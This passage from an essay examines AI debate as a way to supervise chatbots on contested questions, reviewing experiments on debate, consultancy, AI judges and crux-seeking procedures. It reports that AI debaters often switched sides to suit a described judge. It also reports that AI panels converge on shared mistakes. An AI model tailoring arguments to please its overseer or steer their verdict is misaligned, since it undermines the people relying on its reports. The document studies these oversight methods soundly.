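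That figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some reflect coherent local or practical views. The study shows what the data omit when only one answer per prompt is chosen as the winner, but it didn't train a reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on those data would behave.

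Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement is also worth preserving because it contains knowledge. People who have experienced a form of abuse and thought about it together may recognise it when others don't, and a majority vote would discard what they noticed. Seeing disagreement also helps users judge how confident to be in an answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that this applies to factual tasks as well as moral ones. If only one security tester spots a privacy risk, that tester may know something the others don't.

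They don't conclude that a system should preserve every minority view. The value of a perspective comes from relevant knowledge, which belonging to a demographic group doesn't guarantee. They suggest giving competing views equal space when the views are equally well justified, and proportional space when there is a justified consensus. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how well justified each view is, and on a contested concept that will often be part of the dispute.

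Disagreement is also harder to represent when a system has to act. A chatbot can explain both sides of the argument about shouting at ministers, but it must either write the post or refuse. If it chose at random in proportion to the votes, it would help four users in ten and refuse the other six, though all ten had made the same request. The users it refused could fairly complain that it had treated them differently for no reason.

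A compromise such as C treats everyone alike and leaves neither side badly off. It suits cases where people care more about avoiding a bad result than about getting their favourite. But a system that always seeks broad acceptability may produce bland answers, and the compromise depends on which alternatives someone thought to include. Fazelpour and Fleisher also criticise methods that seek consensus without letting people respond to each other's reasons. If one side has a better argument or has noticed a risk, a compromise fails to use that information.

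The third position is that the developer should adopt one rule, publish it with reasons that people on both sides can assess, and apply it to everyone. Users then know what to expect, and critics can challenge the rule instead of guessing at it from the chatbot's behaviour. The objection is that the people who write the rule impose their conception on everyone else, and publishing it doesn't make it fair. But training a reward model on majority choices also imposes a conception, without giving reasons that anyone could challenge.

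The case for a public rule is strongest when a system has to choose one option, while answers to questions can often include several views. A developer might therefore have the chatbot describe the dispute when someone asks whether shouting at a minister is harassment, but apply a published rule when someone asks it to write the post. Ben's labels and reasons would still be useful even if the rule went against him. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend collecting people's justifications along with their judgements, and the developer could use those justifications to review the rule, particularly if it blocked ordinary calls for protest.

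## Supervising AI on questions whose answer is disputed

After a developer publishes a rule, someone still has to check whether the chatbot's answers follow it. A person can do this alone for a short post about a minister, but perhaps not for a long legal analysis they only partly understand. One proposal is to have AIs argue about the answer in front of a person, who then decides between them. Experiments give this proposal some support, but nearly all used questions with known answers.

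### Why debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and training rewards each AI for winning. The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this assumption holds in a particular setting.

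Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question the AI. They normally assign the answer at random, so the AI argues for the wrong one about half the time.

An example adapted from Irving and colleagues shows how debate could help a judge who knows much less than the debaters. Suppose an AI claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't easily check the total. The opponent asks for separate counts below and above 500, then points to the half where the count is too high. They keep halving the range, and after about ten steps the first AI has to defend a claim about a single number, for example that 899 is prime. The judge can see that this is false by checking that 29 × 31 = 899.

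Debate works because the argument ends in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

Checking facts may not settle a dispute about a contested concept. Suppose two AIs debate whether the post about shouting at the housing minister is harassment. If one falsely claims that the post gives her home address, the other can refute this by quoting the post. But once they agree on the facts, one argues that her privacy matters more and the other that protest does. Neither is lying, so the premise gives no reason to expect the better view to win.

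Debate is also better suited to questions where one false step would invalidate the whole case, because it follows a single line of argument. A judgement about harassment may instead depend on several considerations together, none of them decisive, and a debate that pursues only one can leave out most of what matters.

A rule that every statement must be accurate doesn't stop debaters from misleading the judge, even in the factual part of a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can frame truthful evidence to steer how the judge interprets it.

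### Judges with opposed beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The judges answered before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Each format had 448 sessions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

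| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for sceptics (a difference that could be due to chance). Both groups gained about seven points from debate relative to their first answers. The gap between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

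Consultancy did badly partly because the consultant was so often wrong. The paper's detailed results imply that judges finished with the right answer in about 84 per cent of sessions where the consultant defended it and 37 per cent where the consultant defended the wrong one. In both cases, about 61 per cent had the right answer at the start. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, consultancy would produce more correct answers than debate did.

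### Votes, discussions and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

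| Format | Correct before (%) | Correct after debate or consultancy (%) | Correct after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 | |
| Debate, then a group discussion | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, with a majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |

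The gains from ordinary debate and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the other gains were not. The vote results came from a new analysis of answers participants had already given, so they don't independently confirm the benefit of debate.

The 16-point gain should also be treated with some caution. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and ten points below the consultancy group. If part of that gap was bad luck, the group would probably have improved somewhat on a second attempt anyway. The two groups' final scores differed by only nine points, and judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 members, so chance could explain the difference. The result is more convincing because Rahman and colleagues found one in the same direction.

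After debate, the accuracy of AI judges rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 (possibly by chance) and from 72.3 to 47.5 for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. All three are well behind today's best models, which may be better judges.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to start with a true or a false general belief, and had them discuss the debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised accuracy from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent among judges with the true belief, but lowered it from 10.9 to 3.9 per cent among those with the false one. Debate made both kinds of judge more committed to their assigned belief. An AI judge instructed to apply one conception of harassment might react in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

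Discussion then pulled these judges towards the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In panels of seven identical models, minority judges gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. This suggests that using several copies of one model provides little protection against a mistake they share.

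### When the AI is usually right

In most real supervision, the AI chooses its own answer and is right more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 192 people. Each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language, then questioned GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

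Participants ended up 71 per cent accurate, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers, which were 75 per cent accurate.

Half of the participants first read arguments by the AI for both possible answers. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the analysis found no overall benefit. They did better, however, on the questions the AI had got wrong. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

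Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study read one argument for each side and then talked to a single AI. There was no real exchange between debaters, so the results don't refute the case for debate. But they raise the harder question of whether debate adds anything to an AI that is usually right. Debate can beat a random consultant, who is wrong half the time, without doing this. Supervision is worthwhile only if the judge corrects more errors than they introduce.

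Factors unrelated to the evidence can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and found that changing only how one side presented its arguments shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

### Controversial is not the same as contested

All these experiments had an answer key. People argue angrily about masks, but laboratory measurements can show which kind blocks more particles, and a judge who sincerely denies the result is still mistaken. But someone who thinks protest matters more than a minister's quiet dinner isn't necessarily mistaken.

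Researchers use questions with known answers so that they can score the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early plan for debate experiments with human judges, proposes starting with these questions and then moving towards questions about values, since debate is meant for problems where no other source of truth exists.

It also warns that debate may amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A judge who is willing to correct a bias once someone points it out could become less biased, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed could reward debaters for exploiting it. The experiments on COVID-19 and technology suggest that people can often correct false beliefs about facts. They don't show that people can tell a better conception of harassment from a worse one, or that either side would recognise the change as a correction.

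### Debate on subjective questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions without an answer key, a year before their experiments with 507 people. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models answered several wordings of each question, and the researchers kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated these questions with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

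In part of the experiment, the debaters could choose which side to defend. When they read a description of the judge, written so that the judge would probably disagree with them, they often switched to the side the judge would prefer. They rarely switched without a description. A supervisor should therefore not assume that an AI defends the answer it would give when asked directly.

The debaters won more often when they argued for their own view. When they spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage. Another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

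The study could measure which side persuaded the judge, whether speaking order mattered and how stable the verdicts were. It could not measure accuracy, because there was no correct answer to compare the verdicts with. It also had no human judges, so it doesn't show how people would respond.

Carro and colleagues interpret the advantage of arguing for one's own view as support for the premise of debate. On their account, an AI that defends a view it doesn't hold is in a sense lying, even if the view isn't false. But the advantage could also arise if the models had learned similar moral views from similar training data, because the judge would then already agree with the debater's own view. Consistent with this, the judge chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time across repeated debates on the same question, even though the debaters changed. Researchers could separate the two explanations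 by looking only at questions on which the judge and the debater start with different views.

Stable verdicts could also give a developer false confidence. An AI judge that calls the same answers demeaning after every debate may be applying the conception of "demeaning" it started with. The developer can check by asking the judge for verdicts without any debate. If these nearly always match the verdicts given after debate, the choice of judge largely determined the result.

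### Letting the models resolve what they can

Debaters have no reason to concede anything, even when the other side is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that two AIs with different answers instead look for the crux, which is the premise, reasoning step or smaller question on which their disagreement depends. They examine the evidence on it, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker AI judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

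The experiments used 620 very difficult exam questions on which only one of the two AIs was right. The judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this procedure, compared with 49.2 per cent after an ordinary debate and 57.0 per cent after reading separate arguments from each AI. The advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

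However, the judges did little independent checking. The AIs reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge almost always accepted the agreed answer. Since only about 62 per cent of the final answers were right, more than a third of the exchanges must have ended with both AIs settling on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Always accepting the answer of the more accurate AI in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time on average, although a judge wouldn't normally know which AI that was. The procedure also assumes that both AIs are honestly looking for the truth.

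For contested concepts, agreement in 96 per cent of cases would be a warning sign. Two AIs could agree that a post is harassment because they learned the same conception of harassment in training, and the judge would never hear about the dispute. The search for a crux is still useful if the team changes the condition for ending the procedure. The AIs should try to agree on facts, then list any disagreement about values without trying to settle it.

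### Is this answer demeaning?

Suppose a 74-year-old woman asks a chatbot how to set up online banking. The chatbot gives correct instructions, but first tells her that many people her age find this hard and that she might ask a grandchild to sit with her. The developer wants to know whether the answer is demeaning. Ana says it is and Ben says it isn't.

In this imaginary example, the team asks Ana and Ben before any debate what evidence would change their minds. Ana would withdraw her objection if the chatbot gave the same advice to users of every age. Ben would change his verdict if most older users felt belittled by the answer. Both conditions are questions of fact. Two AIs then argue opposite sides, and the team checks the claims on which the AIs disagree.

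| Factual question | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did she ask for extra help? | Read the conversation | No |
| Did her age prompt the advice? | Ask the same question 50 times as a 74-year-old and 50 times as a 30-year-old | The chatbot suggests a relative 41 times to the older user and twice to the younger |
| Do older users feel belittled? | Show the answer to 200 of them | 70 do and 130 don't |
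| Do the instructions leave anything out? | Compare them with the bank's own | No |

The premise of debate applies here. If one AI claims that the chatbot gives everyone the same advice, the other can refute it with the comparison between ages. The debaters may also think of tests that Ana, Ben and the developer would have missed, such as whether the chatbot reacts the same way to a spelling mistake.

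Ana keeps her verdict because the advice did depend on age, and Ben keeps his because most older users didn't mind. They now accept the same four findings and still disagree, because they have different conceptions of "demeaning". For Ana, an answer is demeaning if it treats someone as less capable because of the group they belong to. For Ben, it is demeaning if it makes most of the people it addresses feel small. Someone with a third conception might say an answer can't be demeaning if it gives the user everything she needs. This disagreement is the evaluative remainder, which is what is left of the question when people agree on the facts.

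The separation is imperfect. A debater who proposes the test with different ages has already suggested that unequal treatment matters, and the survey result may depend on whether the question uses the word "belittled" or "uncomfortable". People can also misjudge their own cruxes. If the chatbot had given everyone the same advice, Ana might have objected to its tone instead. The team should therefore write down each stated crux before collecting the evidence. Someone who finds a new reason after every test probably has a disagreement about values that they haven't put into words.

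Debate can still expose inconsistency in the remainder. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of job applications. People may not know which applicant deserves an interview, but most agree that the decision shouldn't depend on whether the name sounds Black or white. Similarly, a debater could ask Ben whether he would accept the same answer if it told a woman to ask her husband for help and most women surveyed didn't mind. If he wouldn't, he has to explain the difference or revise his conception. If he would, his position is consistent, but Ana may still reject it.

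### What to do with the remainder

The developer has at least four ways to proceed.

| Method | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of verdicts | The share of people who call the answer demeaning | It doesn't settle what the chatbot should say |
| Jury | One verdict from a chosen group | The verdict depends on who is in the group |
| Deliberation | Verdicts and reasons after discussion | People may give in to the majority |
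| Explicit policy | One written conception for every case | Someone has to choose the conception |

The distribution of people's judgements is the most faithful record of the dispute, provided that the team collects them after people have seen the factual findings. Otherwise, it mixes disagreements about values with mistakes about what the chatbot did. A distribution is enough for a report on how people see the chatbot, but a developer who wants to train on it needs to use one of the methods for turning divided judgements into a reward.

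The reason voting works for facts doesn't carry over to contested concepts, although its success in the experiments by Carro and colleagues makes juries look attractive. Suppose each juror independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a factual question. The majority of a five-person jury will be right 68 per cent of the time, rising to about 85 per cent with 25 jurors and about 98 per cent with 101. If instead 60 per cent of the population shares Ana's conception, the same calculation gives the chance that a random jury will side with Ana. Adding jurors therefore makes the jury more reliable at identifying the more common view, but doesn't help show which view is better.

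Weighting votes by confidence has a similar problem. It made sense for the technology questions because confident people were right more often. On what counts as demeaning, a juror may be confident because they feel strongly or because they have never heard a good argument for the other side. If the developer wants to take strong feelings into account, they should measure how much people care rather than how sure they are.

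The evidence that deliberation helps is weaker than its reputation suggests. Human groups in the 2026 experiments were no more accurate after discussing a debate than before. Requiring a group to agree can also cause problems. In panels of three identical AI models, 54 per cent of minority judges changed their answer when the rules required consensus, compared with 25 per cent when they didn't. But these experiments measured accuracy on factual questions, and discussion of a contested concept has other purposes. Jurors may learn how the answer sounds to an older person, or discover that they all object to the grandchild and not to the reassurance. The team can keep these benefits by recording votes before and after the discussion and not requiring agreement.

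An explicit policy turns much of the remainder back into a question that debate can test. The developer could decide that an answer is demeaning if it assumes less ability because of a user's age and nothing else in the conversation supports the assumption. Two AIs can then argue about whether an answer breaks this rule, and a lie about the comparison between ages would matter to the verdict. Some disputes will return in borderline cases, such as when the user mentions that her eyesight is poor. The policy also doesn't prove Ben wrong, so a report that an answer "is demeaning" should name the conception behind it.

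Sometimes the developer can avoid choosing. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that when people disagree, an AI should look for an action that is reasonable on every view, or leave the question for further human deliberation. Here, Ana and Ben would both accept a chatbot that gave the same clear instructions, left out the remark about age and offered to go more slowly. The paper also regards inaction as a safe fallback in most cases. That is plausible for a drastic decision that can wait, but less so for a customer who needs to pay a bill. A chatbot that refused to help older people with their banking would also be more demeaning than the original answer.

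For this example, rewriting the answer is the best first step because it preserves what both sides value. The developer needs a policy only when no rewrite can do that, and should then keep the distribution of verdicts to see who disagrees with the policy and why. A jury makes most sense when the developer shouldn't choose between the conceptions itself, for instance because one would be much cheaper for the company.

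### Are people right about human preferences by definition?

All four methods rely on human judgement. Jain and colleagues, whose fact-checking experiments found that an AI's verdicts could mislead people, give one reason for people to keep making the decisions even if an AI is better at most other tasks. They argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions of human preference. Human values change, they say, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them.

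The claim is close to a truism if it is about what a person prefers at this moment, but most annotation isn't about that. When Ben estimates how older users will react to the chatbot, he is predicting other people's preferences, and he can be wrong. In the experiment on Wikipedia comments described earlier, people who tried to guess how many others had found a comment toxic chose the right range only about half the time. An AI might well predict older users' reactions better than Ben.

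*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats the preferences people would have on reflection as the goal of alignment. People can also be wrong about these preferences, so a label given at the end of a long shift is only an estimate of them. Suppose Ana would call a certain kind of answer demeaning after careful thought, but does so only 80 per cent of the time when she is working quickly. An AI that had learned her usual verdict could match her considered view every time, and would then be more accurate about her preferences than her own labels.

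AI assistance makes the claim even harder to apply. In the experiment with GPT-3's explanations, people who read opposite arguments rated the same tweets differently. If whatever people say they prefer is correct by definition, both groups were right, and so is any group whose minds an AI has changed, by whatever means. Because every answer meets this standard, it can't be used to tell whether the AI helped people or manipulated them.

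Jain and colleagues could reply that only the preference people hold without AI help counts. That would make manipulation visible, but it would also exclude improvements. Ana's view after seeing the comparison between ages is better informed than her first reaction, even if an AI suggested the test. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that asking people whether they prefer A to B may produce more accurate answers if they are asked to judge in light of a particular argument. The paper doesn't test this, and whoever selects the argument gains influence over the answer.

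The case for keeping people involved is stronger if it rests on their right to decide rather than on their accuracy. An AI that could predict every vote in an election would still have no right to cast the votes, because elections let people decide as well as measure what they want. Older users have a similar claim to a say in how chatbots speak to them, however well an AI can predict their answers. This argument doesn't depend on people being better judges, so it will still apply if AI becomes better at prediction.

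People exercise little authority, however, if an AI chose everything they saw before they decided. A developer can test for this influence by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts with arguments for different conceptions. Suppose 60 per cent call the banking answer demeaning after reading the case for Ana's view, and 35 per cent do after reading the case for Ben's. The difference shows that many people's views on this question aren't settled, so neither figure is their true preference, and that whoever wrote the argument would have decided the majority verdict. The developer should then report both figures, let the users question both arguments, and treat any rule it adopts in the meantime as its own choice.
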